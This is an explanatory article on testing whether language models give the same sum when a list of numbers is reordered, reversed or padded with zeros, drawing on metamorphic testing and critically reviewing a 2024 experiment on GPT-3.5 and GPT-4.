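# Testing whether language models give the same sum when a list is reordered, reversed or padded with zeros

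## What the test asks of a language model

Reordering a list of numbers or adding zeros to it does not change its sum. The lists [1, 2, 3], [3, 2, 1] and [0, 0, 3, 2, 1] all sum to 6, so a system that adds correctly must answer 6 for each. Researchers use this fact to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model for the sum of several versions of one list and compare the answers.

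The original list is the source list, and each changed version of it is a variant. The test checks for invariance, which means that the answer stays the same under a given change of the input. A pocket calculator passes such a test trivially, but a language model may or may not pass because of how it takes in the list and produces an answer.

### How a list reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the prompt into tokens. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the sequence so far. The surrounding software picks one, often the most probable, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass. The model generates the answer to a sum in the same way as any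 other text.

According to *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025), existing tokenizers treat a number like any other word, splitting it from left to right according to a fixed vocabulary. Because vocabularies differ, 347 is a single token in one model and three tokens, 3, 4 and 7, in another. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) sorts open models by the largest integer that has its own token. Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 have multi-digit tokens, while Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 take numbers one digit at a time. Llama 2 and Llama 3 fall into different groups, so a model's family name doesn't reliably show how it splits numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the newer Llama versions and the latest open GPT models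 have a token for every number of up to three digits. Under that scheme, 1234 takes two tokens, which are 123 and 4 if the number is split from the left.

The split affects how much arithmetic a single forward pass has to do. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) illustrates this with 347 + 231. A model with multi-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one pass, while a model with single-digit tokens needs only the 5 at first and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later passes. The difference shrinks when columns carry. In 347 + 253 = 600, the first digit depends on a carry that starts in the last column, so even a digit-by-digit model has to consider all three columns before it writes anything.

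To someone adding on paper, [1, 2, 3] and its reversal, [3, 2, 1], are the same problem. A language model receives them as two different token sequences and computes a separate set of probabilities for each. If p(t | x) is the probability that token t comes next after the prompt x, and x′ is the same prompt with the list reversed, then correct addition requires "6" to be the most probable next token under both p(t | x) and p(t | x′). The definition of a language model doesn't require the two to match.

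An ordinary adding program also goes through the list in order. Its running total is 1, 3, 6 for the first list and 3, 5, 6 for the second. Each step is exact, so the final totals must match. A language model has learned whatever procedure it uses from text, and that procedure may be exact for some sequences and only approximate for others. It also learns from text that order matters, since "an old person helping a young person" changes meaning when the two people are swapped. The model has to learn that a list of numbers to be added is an exception.

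### Immediate answers, reasoning and tools

A model can arrive at a sum in quite different ways, and the same test measures something different in each case.

The model may answer immediately, without writing out any steps. For example, the first token after the prompt may be "6". All the adding then happens inside the network, in one forward pass, or in one pass per token if the answer has several tokens.

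The model may instead write out its reasoning first, which is called a chain of thought. For [0, 0, 3, 2, 1] that could be "0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 3 = 3, 3 + 2 = 5, 5 + 1 = 6". Each partial sum becomes part of the text that the model reads before it writes the next one, so no single pass has to add up the whole list. This makes the output longer. On harder operations such as multiplication and division, Kreitner and colleagues saw models use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

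The model may instead call a tool. It writes a line of code such as sum([0, 0, 3, 2, 1]), another program runs the line, and the model reports the result. The invariance then comes from the other program, and the test only checks whether the model copied the list without dropping or altering a number. Copying is a source of error in long lists, but it has little to do with addition.

Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and reasoning "crutches", arguing that they let a model calculate correctly without building up any numerical skill of its own. That complaint is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a network can compute internally, but it matters less to someone who wants the right total on an invoice. Testers studying internal computation should ask for immediate answers and switch tools off, while those who care about correct totals should leave the system as its users will find it.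 Results from one setting are weak evidence about the other.

Testers cannot always tell whether a model used a calculator or other tool. In their tests, Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, and the written reasoning looked consistent with that. But they could not rule out hidden tool use in proprietary systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, so they treat those systems' scores as an upper bound.

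### A method from software testing

Metamorphic testing is an established technique that checks one output of a program against another. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right, but many programs have no practical one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and metamorphic testing addresses it. The standard example is a route planner that reports a shortest path from a to b through a large network. Confirming that no shorter path exists might require listing every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network. But if every connection has the same length in both directions, the shortest path from b to a must be as long as the one from a to b. A tester who runs the program both ways and gets different lengths has therefore found a fault without needing to know the true distance.

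Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* and chose the name because new test cases evolve from old ones. One of their examples resembles reordering a list. A tester runs a program that solves a system of linear equations, then swaps two of the equations and runs it again. The solution must stay the same, but the program may compute it differently, for instance by dividing by a different coefficient, and this may expose a fault that did not appear in the first run. In a survey of the method, Segura, Sánchez and colleagues trace it to the 1998 report but note that people testing numerical programs had already used identities to check outputs.

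The definitions now in use come from a review that T. Y. Chen wrote with six colleagues twenty years later, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of the function under test that connects two or more inputs with their outputs. "Necessary" means that the property follows logically from what the function is. The inputs that the tester starts with are source inputs. Those that the tester builds from them, following the relation, are follow-up inputs. In a test on sums the source input is the source list, the follow-up inputs are its variants, and the relation is an equation. With f for true addition, x₁ = [1, 2, 3] and x₂ = [3, 2, 1]:

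f(x₁) = f(x₂)

The tester then replaces f with the system under test, P, runs P on both lists and checks whether P(x₁) = P(x₂). If the two outputs differ, P is faulty.

A relation can require the output to change by a known amount, as well as to stay the same. *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs*, by Murphy and Kaiser, uses a sum function as its teaching example. Shuffling or reversing the numbers must leave the total unchanged, and including a new number t must raise it by exactly t. Zero padding, which adds zeros to the list as extra elements, is the second rule with t equal to zero.

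Testing a language model requires one further rule, because the input contains an instruction as well as data. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) treat each input as a pair of text and instruction, and transform only the text. For a sum, the wording of the request stays fixed while the list changes. Otherwise a changed answer might be due to the wording.

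Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give an example in *LLMORPH* of what such a test can find. They told GPT-4o that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, asked which geological features glaciers form, and allowed it to answer "unknown". GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", since the text does not say. When they added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque".

*Basic Arithmetic Properties in the Space of Language Model Prompts* (Krubiński, 2023) brought this kind of check to language model arithmetic by testing whether 13 + 37 and 37 + 13 get the same answer on average. *Exploring Group and Symmetry Principles in Large Language Models* (Imani and Palangi, 2024) extended it to lists with added zeros, using [1, 2, 3], [3, 2, 1] and [0, 0, 3, 2, 1] as a worked example.

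### Why compare answers when the true sum is known

Sums have no oracle problem, because any computer can supply the true total and the tester can mark every answer right or wrong. If a model gives the true sum for every version of every list, there is no need to check relations between its answers, since they are all correct and therefore agree. The comparison becomes useful when some answers are wrong, or when nobody has tried the other versions yet.

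Untried versions of an input matter because a correct answer can be an accident of the particular input. The 1998 report gives an example in which a program searches for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving the range in which the number can lie. A mistake in the code makes it skip one element each time it moves to the upper half. When it searches for 25, it correctly returns position 6, because it happens to jump over 18 and land on 25. When it searches for either neighbour, 18 or 40, it fails. Every answer was easy to check, but there had been no reason to try the neighbours. Chen and colleagues make the same point on a larger scale with the Siemens suite, a set of seven small programs on which researchers had tried out testing methods for two decades. Metamorphic testing found new faults in three of them.

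Relations also help to sort the errors. Consider two invented models, each of which gets two lists in their original and reversed order.

| List | True sum | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| [3, 2, 1] | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| [4, 5, 8] | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| [8, 5, 4] | 17 | 16 | 18 |

Both models get two answers out of four right, so their accuracy, the share of answers that equal the true sum, is 50%. They differ in agreement, because Model A gives the same answer to both versions of each list and Model B never does. Model A has some trouble with the numbers 4, 5 and 8, whatever their order, while Model B's answers change with how the list is written, which should not affect the sum. These faults need different fixes, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them. Accuracy can also mislead, since a benchmark with only the first and third lists would give Model B 100%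 and Model A 50%.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, sometimes even when the software always picks the most probable token. Before attributing Model B's errors to the order of the list, a tester therefore has to know how often its answer changes when the list stays the same.

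Arithmetic has an advantage over most uses of the method on language models because the relation is exact. Two orderings of a list have the same sum, so if the model's answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody has added up the list. Two paraphrases of a sentence may differ slightly in meaning, so a changed answer is not always a mistake. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults.

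A model can satisfy these relations and still add incorrectly. A program that printed 6 in reply to every list would satisfy every reordering and padding relation, but it would be wrong for any list that doesn't total 6. Chen and colleagues describe relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For sums, testers can easily compute the true total as well and score the answers against both the relations and that total.

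## Changes to a list that must leave its sum alone

Each change in the test relies on particular rules of addition, and a model may follow one rule and break another. Four of these rules are the axioms of a group, which is a set together with an operation that combines any two of its elements. For the integers under addition, the axioms are:

- Closure: the sum of two integers is an integer.
- Identity: adding zero changes nothing, so a + 0 = 0 + a = a. Zero is the identity element.
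- Inverse: every integer a has a negative, −a, with a + (−a) = 0.
- Associativity: grouping doesn't matter, so (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).

Integer addition is also commutative, meaning that a + b = b + a. Commutativity is not a group axiom, and many groups lack it.

The table applies the usual changes to the source list [4, 7, 2, 9], whose sum is 22.

| Change | Variant | Rules behind it |
|---|---|---|
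| Swap two elements | [9, 7, 2, 4] | commutativity, associativity |
| Reverse | [9, 2, 7, 4] | commutativity, associativity |
| Shuffle at random | [7, 9, 4, 2] | commutativity, associativity |
| Move a block | [2, 9, 4, 7] | commutativity, associativity |
| Add zeros at the end | [4, 7, 2, 9, 0, 0] | identity |
| Add zeros at the start | [0, 0, 4, 7, 2, 9] | identity |
| Add zeros in the middle | [4, 7, 0, 0, 2, 9] | identity |
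| Add zeros at random | [4, 0, 7, 2, 0, 9] | identity |
| Add a cancelling pair | [4, 7, 5, 2, −5, 9] | inverse, identity, commutativity, associativity |
| Sum sublists first | [[4, 7, 2], [9]] | associativity |

### Why reordering is safe

Let s be the running total at some point in the list, and let a and b be the next two numbers. Then:

(s + a) + b = s + (a + b) = s + (b + a) = (s + b) + a

The middle step uses commutativity, and the steps on either side use associativity. Swapping two neighbours therefore changes only one running total. In the source list, swapping the 7 and the 2 in 4 + 7 + 2 changes the running total after two numbers from 11 to 6. The total after three numbers is still 13, so the rest of the calculation is the same.

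Any other reordering is a series of swaps between neighbours. Exchanging the 4 and the 9 takes five swaps, three to move the 4 right past 7, 2 and 9, and then two to move the 9 left past 2 and 7. Reversing the list takes six, because each of its six pairs of numbers has to change order. The Lean community's *List Permutations*, part of a library of computer-checked mathematics, defines reordering through such swaps. It also states the consequence that the sum of a list does not depend on the order of its elements if they commute with each other.

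The proof that moving a block preserves the sum is shorter. Associativity lets us group the sum as (4 + 7) + (2 + 9), and applying commutativity once gives (2 + 9) + (4 + 7).

Reordering a list leaves its sum unchanged because addition is both commutative and associative, and neither property is enough alone. Averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative, so order can change the result. Averaging 1 with 2 and the result with 3 gives 2.25, while starting from the other end gives 1.75. Rearranging three cards satisfies all four group axioms, including associativity, but isn't commutative. If the cards start as A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, while swapping the last two first gives C, A, B.

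A test that reorders a list does not test closure, although Imani and Palangi gave it that name, so "reordering test" is a better name. A model that answers 6 for [1, 2, 3] and 7 for [3, 2, 1] has not violated closure, since both answers are integers. An answer of 6.5 would violate it.

The labels matter because a model can do well on one property and badly on another. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on strings of facts such as "ab = c". The letters stood for elements of a group, and their meanings changed from one string to the next. Given 50 facts, the model got 98% right when it could answer by swapping the first two letters of a known fact and 99% when it had to recognise the identity element, but only 60% when it had to combine facts using associativity. These results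 are weak evidence about how a chatbot adds integers, because they come from a four-layer network trained on abstract symbols, but they are still a good reason to report each kind of change separately.

### Zeros, cancelling pairs and sublists

Adding a zero anywhere in the list doesn't change the running total (s + 0 = s). Padding therefore preserves the sum without relying on commutativity or associativity, as long as the other numbers keep their order.

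Testers often pad and reorder a list at once. The variant [0, 0, 3, 2, 1] of [1, 2, 3] does both, so a wrong answer could be due to either change. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024) separated the two changes in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*. They used addition modulo n, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. To test the identity property, they took a list such as 5, 2, 5, 2, 3 and inserted one zero at each of the six possible positions. They put the unpadded list in the training data and all six padded versions in the test data. If they had trained on even one padded version, the model could have got the other five right by reordering alone.

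Chang and colleagues also guarded against a model that ignores order everywhere. They mixed in operations for which order matters, including an associative but non-commutative one that always returns the element on its right.

A cancelling pair is a number and its negative. If the two are neighbours, adding them to a running total s leaves it unchanged, since (s + a) + (−a) = s + (a + (−a)) = s + 0 = s. If other numbers stand between them, commutativity is also needed to bring them together. In the table's example, the running total goes 4, 11, 16, 18, 13, 22. This is harder than padding with zeros because the model has to subtract, and an error may reflect trouble with negative numbers in general.

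Imani and Palangi's inverse test adds the negative of every element, which takes the total to 0 instead of leaving it unchanged. They point out that a model's bias towards answering 0 could distort the result, and suggest adding fewer negatives. Adding cancelling pairs avoids this problem because the total doesn't change, provided that the original list doesn't sum to 0.

Splitting a list into sublists relies on associativity alone if the numbers keep their order. *Analysis I, Section 7.1*, a computer-checked version of a textbook chapter on finite sums, includes a lemma that the sum of one stretch of a sequence plus the sum of the next equals the sum of both together. It also defines the sum of no numbers as 0, so an empty sublist doesn't change the total. The split of [1, 2, 3] into [[1, 3], [2]], which Imani and Palangi list under associativity, also needs commutativity because it moves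 the 3 ahead of the 2. Splitting also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, since two sublists require three sums.

### Counting the variants

A list of n different numbers has n! orders, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. That makes 6 orders for three numbers, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. Repeated numbers reduce the count, since exchanging two equal numbers changes nothing. If the repeated values occur m₁, m₂, … times, the number of orders is:

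n! / (m₁! × m₂! × …)

The list [2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6] has 6! / (2! × 2!) = 180 distinct orders, instead of the 720 it would have if all six numbers were different. A list of n ones has only n!/n! = 1 order, so it can't be used for a reordering test, because reversing or shuffling it gives back the same prompt.

Padding a list of ones with zeros gives it distinct arrangements to test. With n ones and z zeros, the zeros can occupy any z of the n + z positions, so the number of arrangements is the binomial coefficient C(n + z, z). Five ones and two zeros have C(7, 2) = 21 arrangements, with the zeros next to each other in 6 and apart in 15. Imani and Palangi illustrate their padding test with four of the 21: three with both zeros at the end, at the start or in the middle, and one random arrangement. The count rises quickly, reaching 184,756 for ten ones and ten zeros.

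The same formula counts the ways to add zeros to any list that has none, as long as its numbers keep their order. If the numbers may move as well, multiply that count by the number of ways to order them. Five different non-zero numbers can be ordered in 120 ways and two zeros can be placed among them in 21 ways, which gives 120 × 21 = 2,520 arrangements.

### Choosing from a large set

Running all 120 orders of a five-number list is practical, but for ten numbers a tester has to sample. A standard shuffle, such as Python's random.shuffle, is designed to make every order equally likely. To add z zeros to a list of n numbers, the tester should draw z different positions at random from the n + z positions in the new list. If the tester instead picks a gap in the source list separately for each of two zeros, each placement with the zeros apart is twice as likely as each placement with them together.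 The tester should also discard any variant identical to the source list, which can easily occur when numbers repeat.

The number of random orders to test depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch. If a share p of all orders changes the model's answer, k random orders will all miss the failure with probability of about (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 10%, one order misses it 90% of the time, 20 orders 12% and 30 orders 4%.

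Reversal alone is a weak test. It is only one of the n! ways to order n numbers, and it keeps adjacent numbers adjacent and leaves the middle number of an odd-length list in place. Suppose a model always skips the middle number. It answers 25 for [4, 7, 2, 9, 5], whose sum is 27, and 25 again for the reversed list, so reversal doesn't reveal the error. Moving the 2 to the front does, because the model then skips the 7 and answers 20.

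Some evidence on how many orders are enough comes from multiple-choice questions, where the order of the answer options shouldn't matter either. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, ran ten fairly small models on 17 sets of questions, using every possible order of the options. They recorded the share of questions on which a model's answer changed at least once, then used R² (1 for a perfect fit, 0 for none) to measure how closely the rate from a few orders tracked this full rate.

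| Orders used | R² with the full rate |
|---|---|
| One random pair | 0.479 |
| Original and reversed | 0.829 |
| As many random orders as there are options | 0.941 |
| All cyclic shifts (moving the first option to the end, repeatedly) | 0.953 |

Reversal did much better than the random pair, though Goliakova and colleagues found that results vary a lot from one random pair to another. Four or five orders, the usual number of options, did better than either pair. The researchers take the poor results from random pairs as a sign that two orders are not enough.

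Sums may behave differently from multiple-choice questions. Four answer options have only 24 possible orders, so four cyclic shifts cover a sixth of them, whereas ten shifts of a ten-number list cover almost none of its possible orders. Cyclic shifts also keep nearly all neighbouring numbers together. For sums, a few dozen random orders plus the reversal are probably a safer choice.

### Padding a list and padding a number

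In research on arithmetic in neural networks, "reversing" and "zero padding" can also mean changing the digits inside a number. Both are training techniques, used mostly for small transformers that learn addition from scratch. Researchers may write the answer to 347 + 253 as 006 instead of 600, so that the network produces the units digit first and can work out each carry before it needs it. They may also write 47 + 5 as 047 + 005, so that digits in the same column line up.

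Reversing the list [12, 39] gives [39, 12], which still sums to 51. Reversing the digits of each number instead gives [21, 93], which sums to 114, so digit reversal can't be used to make variants that should keep the same sum. The reversed digits represent the original numbers only if the network has learned to read them backwards.

Zero padding a list turns [12, 39] into [12, 39, 0], while padding its numbers gives [012, 039]. Leading zeros normally keep a number's value but change its tokens. They can also change the value if the model writes code, because 012 means ten in the programming language C. A trailing zero, as in 120, multiplies the number by ten. A result showing that reversing or padding individual numbers improves addition in a small transformer is therefore not evidence about whether a chatbot gives the same sum for every order of a list.

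### Changes that look harmless

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 propose metamorphic relations for nine programs, one of which sums a list. A proposal received no marks unless it specified the source test case, the rule for changing it and the expected relation between the outputs. Writing out all three also helps when testing sums, because several plausible changes to a list do not produce the expected relation.

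Changing the number format often causes mistakes in these tests. In a list separated by commas, writing 1234 as 1,234 can split it in two, so [1,234, 5] may mean 1234 + 5 = 1239 or 1 + 234 + 5 = 240. A German reader would take 1.234 to mean 1234. Writing 12 as "twelve" keeps the value, but if the answer changes, the cause may be the format. Changing the tokens or separators can have similar effects, so a reordering test should keep them the same.

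Computers usually store decimals with limited precision, so addition is no longer associative and reordering a list can change its sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them from right to left gives 0.6. Adding a number and its negative to a list can also change the sum. For example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1, because 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶. Using integers and exact integer arithmetic avoids these errors. If the task requires decimals, the tester should compute the reference sum exactly and state how to round the final answer.

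Minus signs have to move with their numbers. 9 − 4 − 2 is 3, and its reversal is −2 − 4 + 9, which is also 3. Reversing the numbers but leaving the signs in place gives 2 − 4 − 9 = −11. Removing duplicates is another mistake, and converting a list to a set does this without warning in some software. [3, 3, 5] sums to 11, but the set {3, 5} sums to 8.

Padding can also make the instruction false. "Add these three numbers" is wrong once the list has two extra zeros, so the prompt shouldn't mention the length. Padded lists are suitable only for testing sums. For example, padding [1, 2, 3] to [1, 2, 3, 0, 0] lowers the average from 2 to 1.2.

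## The 2024 experiment with ones and zeros

Imani and Palangi ran the padding test on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepted longer prompts. They posted their results in February 2024 and last revised them that September. The sums contain only ones, zeros and minus ones, written out with plus and minus signs, as in 1+1+1+1+1+0+0, although they explain the method with [1, 2, 3]. They ran each sum ten times and averaged the accuracy. Open models such as Llama 2 did much worse, so the main results cover only the two OpenAI models.

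### Sums of ones

The baseline was a sum of only ones, from five ones up to 150. Both models were right up to about 35 ones and then got worse, though they were also right at exactly 50 and 100. Those two successes are misleading because GPT-4-32k often answered 50 or 100 when the true total was only close to one of them, so it would have been right at those lengths even without counting accurately.

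Imani and Palangi point out that repeating the question doesn't fix this kind of error. Taking the most common of ten answers removes random errors, but if a model nearly always answers 100 for the sum of 97 ones, the most common answer will also be 100.

To test whether the digit 1 caused this, they also replaced the ones with words such as "apples", "oranges" and "bananas" and asked the models to count them, using 40 to 60 items and 90 to 110 items. GPT-4-32k again tended to answer 50 and 100, so the tendency towards round totals doesn't depend on the digit. The cause may still differ between words and digits. In small open models, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traced miscounting to a component that interferes with repeated words but not with repeated digits.

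### Adding zeros

For each number of ones, Imani and Palangi added zeros amounting to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of that number. For example, they added 10, 20, 30 or 40 zeros to a sum of 40 ones. They put the zeros at the end, at the start, in the middle or in random positions, which made 16 padded versions of each sum.

With zeros mixed in, accuracy fell at much shorter lengths than it did for lists of only ones, and it depended on where the zeros were. The exact lengths are less clear. Imani and Palangi write in their results that accuracy degrades beyond a length of 5, the shortest they tested, and in their conclusion that it reaches 0% after a length of 15. These could both be true if accuracy starts falling right after 5 and reaches 0% by 15, at least for the worst arrangements. They show the accuracies as colours in heatmaps, and the text gives no figure for any particular share or placement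 of zeros.

The figures for plain sums also conflict. The results give 35 ones as the limit, while the conclusion puts accuracy at 0% after 50, which can't be literally true if the models got 100 ones right. The safest reading is that plain sums started to fail somewhere past 35 ones and padded sums between 5 and 15.

### Zeros or length?

Padding a list also makes it longer. With 100% padding, a list of 40 ones becomes 80 elements long, and both models were failing on lists of 80 ones without padding. An error on the padded list could therefore come from the zeros, the extra length or both. Imani and Palangi did not run a control of the same length to separate the two.

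When the lists are short, the models' sums of plain ones can serve as a control for length. Fifteen ones with fifteen zeros make 30 elements, and both models could still add 30 plain ones. If padded sums really had failed completely by that point, the zeros must have made the task harder in some way other than lengthening the list. This argument stops working once the padded list has more than about 35 elements, which happens at 18 ones with 100% padding and at 29 ones with 25%. We can therefore learn little about the effect of the zeros themselves from most of the range up to 150 ones.

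Research on longer prompts also suggests that length alone is unlikely to explain the early failures. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, true-or-false questions that required combining two facts, and padded the text around those facts. Average accuracy fell from 92% on the short versions to 68% at 3,000 tokens. To separate the effect of length from that of irrelevant text, they also padded the prompts with copies of the relevant paragraphs. Accuracy still fell as the prompts grew, but for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant text.

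Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went further and used blank space as padding. Performance still dropped on several tasks, but GPT-4o was unaffected on the task closest to this one. It summed three variables from a list of 50 without error, even with 30,000 whitespace tokens between the list and the question. A sum of fifteen ones and fifteen zeros has only 59 symbols, including the plus signs. Imani and Palangi's suggestion that the models may not retain enough of the context seems a poor explanation for failures on prompts this short.

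Blank space is an imperfect comparison because a model can skip it, whereas a zero is one of the numbers it has been asked to add. A better control would fix the list length at, say, 30 elements and vary how many are zeros. If only the number of elements mattered, accuracy would stay the same. A second control would keep fifteen ones and replace the zeros with the same amount of text that isn't part of the sum. This text can't be copies of the relevant material, as in Levy and colleagues' experiment, because every extra one would change the sum.

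The closest published result is about counting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) varied the number of target items and the total length separately in six open-weight models. The models' immediate answers were only 10% to 48% correct at counts they handled when all the items were alike, so mixing in other items reduced accuracy even at lengths the models could otherwise manage. This fits the early failures with zeros, although the models were counting one kind of item, not adding numbers.

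### Are zeros irrelevant information?

Imani and Palangi describe padding the list with zeros as adding irrelevant information to the prompt, and compare it to adding a useless sentence to a word problem. Their example comes from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, so together they have 12. Adding the sentence "Liz has 4 peaches" doesn't change that total.

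Shi and colleagues took 100 school mathematics problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added one irrelevant sentence at a time. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems when it wrote out its reasoning. With an irrelevant sentence added, its accuracy fell to 72.4%, and it solved every altered version of only 6% of the problems. The 6% figure is close to what an invariance test measures. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They controlled the distracting material more tightly and found that it affected both the models' choice of reasoning steps and their arithmetic.

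Some details support the comparison. Accuracy was lower with sentences on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than with unrelated ones (80.7%), and a zero in a row of ones also looks as if it belongs.

To solve the apple problem, a model has to leave out the irrelevant 4, and a common error in Shi and colleagues' tests was to use the irrelevant number. But adding a zero doesn't change the sum, so a model that adds each number in turn doesn't need to treat zeros differently.

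A model that counts elements instead of adding them would answer 7 for 1+1+1+1+1+0+0, and its answers to longer sums would tend towards the total number of elements. This would be easy to check from the wrong answers, but Imani and Palangi report only accuracy for the padded sums, so we can't tell whether the models counted the zeros, lost track of the ones or guessed a round number.

### Minus ones

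In another test, Imani and Palangi added as many minus ones as there were ones, again at the end, at the start, in the middle or at random, so the correct answer was always 0. Some arrangements failed early, while others gave accurate results. They suggest that the structure of the expression matters, which seems reasonable, but the successes are hard to interpret because the answer never changes. A model could get these sums right because it is biased towards answering 0, or because it notices that the two groups match without counting them. For simplicity, Imani and Palangi left out lists with fewer minus ones than ones.

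One of the printed examples, 1+1+1+1+1−1−1−1−1, is also wrong. It has five ones and four minus ones, so it sums to 1, not 0. The other three examples have five of each, which suggests a typing error. But if the test prompts had the same mistake, the scoring would have marked a correct answer wrong.

### Splitting the sum

For the sublist test, Imani and Palangi cut each sum of ones into two pieces and sent each to the model separately. They then asked the model to add its two answers in a third prompt. They tried pieces of 3/8 and 5/8 of the length, and pieces of 1/4 and 3/4.

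Splitting improved accuracy, and the more even split helped more. The limit on plain sums is enough to explain both results. If a model can handle about 35 ones, what matters is the length of the longer piece:

| Split | Longest sum whose pieces both have at most 35 ones |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 46 |
| 3/8 and 5/8 | 56 |
| Two halves | 70 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Imani and Palangi didn't test equal halves. They report that splitting stops working beyond some length, as one would expect when the longer piece becomes too long.

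The experimenters treat this as a test of associativity, but they applied the rule themselves. The model only had to add two shorter rows of ones and then add two ordinary numbers. Better accuracy shows that shorter sums are easier, but it is only weak evidence about whether a model knows that grouping makes no difference. A more direct test would give the model the whole list in one prompt and vary where the brackets go.

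The printed example also has a mistake here. It divides six ones into a piece of one and a piece of four, which loses a one, as happens when 1.5 and 4.5 are both rounded down. If the code rounded the same way, the 1/4 and 3/4 split would have lost a one from every list whose length isn't a multiple of four. Splitting raised accuracy, so the mistake is probably only in the example, but anyone reusing the method should check that the pieces add up to the original list.

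### Word problems with shuffled sentences

An appendix uses word problems instead of bare sums. In a typical problem, Samantha has some stuffed animals, gets another from her aunt, wins one at school, buys one at the mall and so on, and the question is how many she has at the end. Imani and Palangi shuffled the middle sentences. In a second version, they also shuffled in irrelevant sentences written by GPT-4, for instance about Samantha volunteering at a children's hospital. They tested three models with and without a prompt to reason step by step.

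| Model | Shuffled | Shuffled, with reasoning | Irrelevant sentences added | Irrelevant sentences added, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 100% | 42% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.6% | 33.3% | 18% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6.89% | 47.45% | 1.96% | 5% |

The most striking result in the paper is GPT-4's jump from 16.6% to 100%. With a perfect score, GPT-4 made no errors that sentence order could have caused.

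Without the reasoning prompt, adding the irrelevant sentences raised GPT-4's score from 16.6% to 42%. Imani and Palangi found that the extra text had led GPT-4 to write answers that were closer to step-by-step reasoning, so the increase doesn't mean that irrelevant text is helpful. With the reasoning prompt in both conditions, the irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

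The written answers also show how some of the errors arose. In one story, Samantha ends up with twelve stuffed animals. Llama-2-7B-chat listed the first ten in the right order but left out the last two, one from the shop and one from the neighbour. It answered 10, and its running total was correct for the items it had listed. Mistral-7B-Instruct also left items out, so at least some of these mistakes come from reading the list incompletely rather than from adding incorrectly.

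The table has no column for the original order. GPT-4 may have done just as badly on the stories as first written, so its score of 16.6% on shuffled stories can't be attributed to shuffling. The same model family could add 35 plain ones, so GPT-4 should have been able to add up a dozen stuffed animals, but the story format may have caused the errors.

Imani and Palangi also showed GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a figure and asked which of two others resembled it more. The model recognised an exact copy when it was the first option but not when it was the second. When all three figures were identical, the model called the first option more similar. These are single printed replies, so they illustrate sensitivity to order but do not measure it.

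### Order and agreement

The numerical tests don't show whether models give the same sum when an ordinary list is reordered. The plain sums contained only 1s, so they had only one possible order, and the other tests only moved 0s or -1s around among 1s. Imani and Palangi never gave a model a list like [4, 7, 2, 9] and its reversal. The word problems don't test this either, because nearly every sentence adds exactly one item.

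The scoring also does not measure whether a model gives the same answer to every version of a list, because Imani and Palangi compared each answer only with the true sum. A model that answered 100 for 97 ones and for all 16 padded versions would score 0% on every one, even though its answer never changed. This kind of agreement is quite plausible for the longer lists, since so many answers were near 50 or 100. The evidence that these models violate the identity property is therefore strongest for short lists, where the plain sum was right and the padded one was wrong.

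Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the ones-and-zeros test on models from 2025 or 2026. The limits of 35 plain ones and 5 to 15 padded ones apply to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-32k and can't be assumed to hold for current models.

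## Lists of repeated ones are a test of counting

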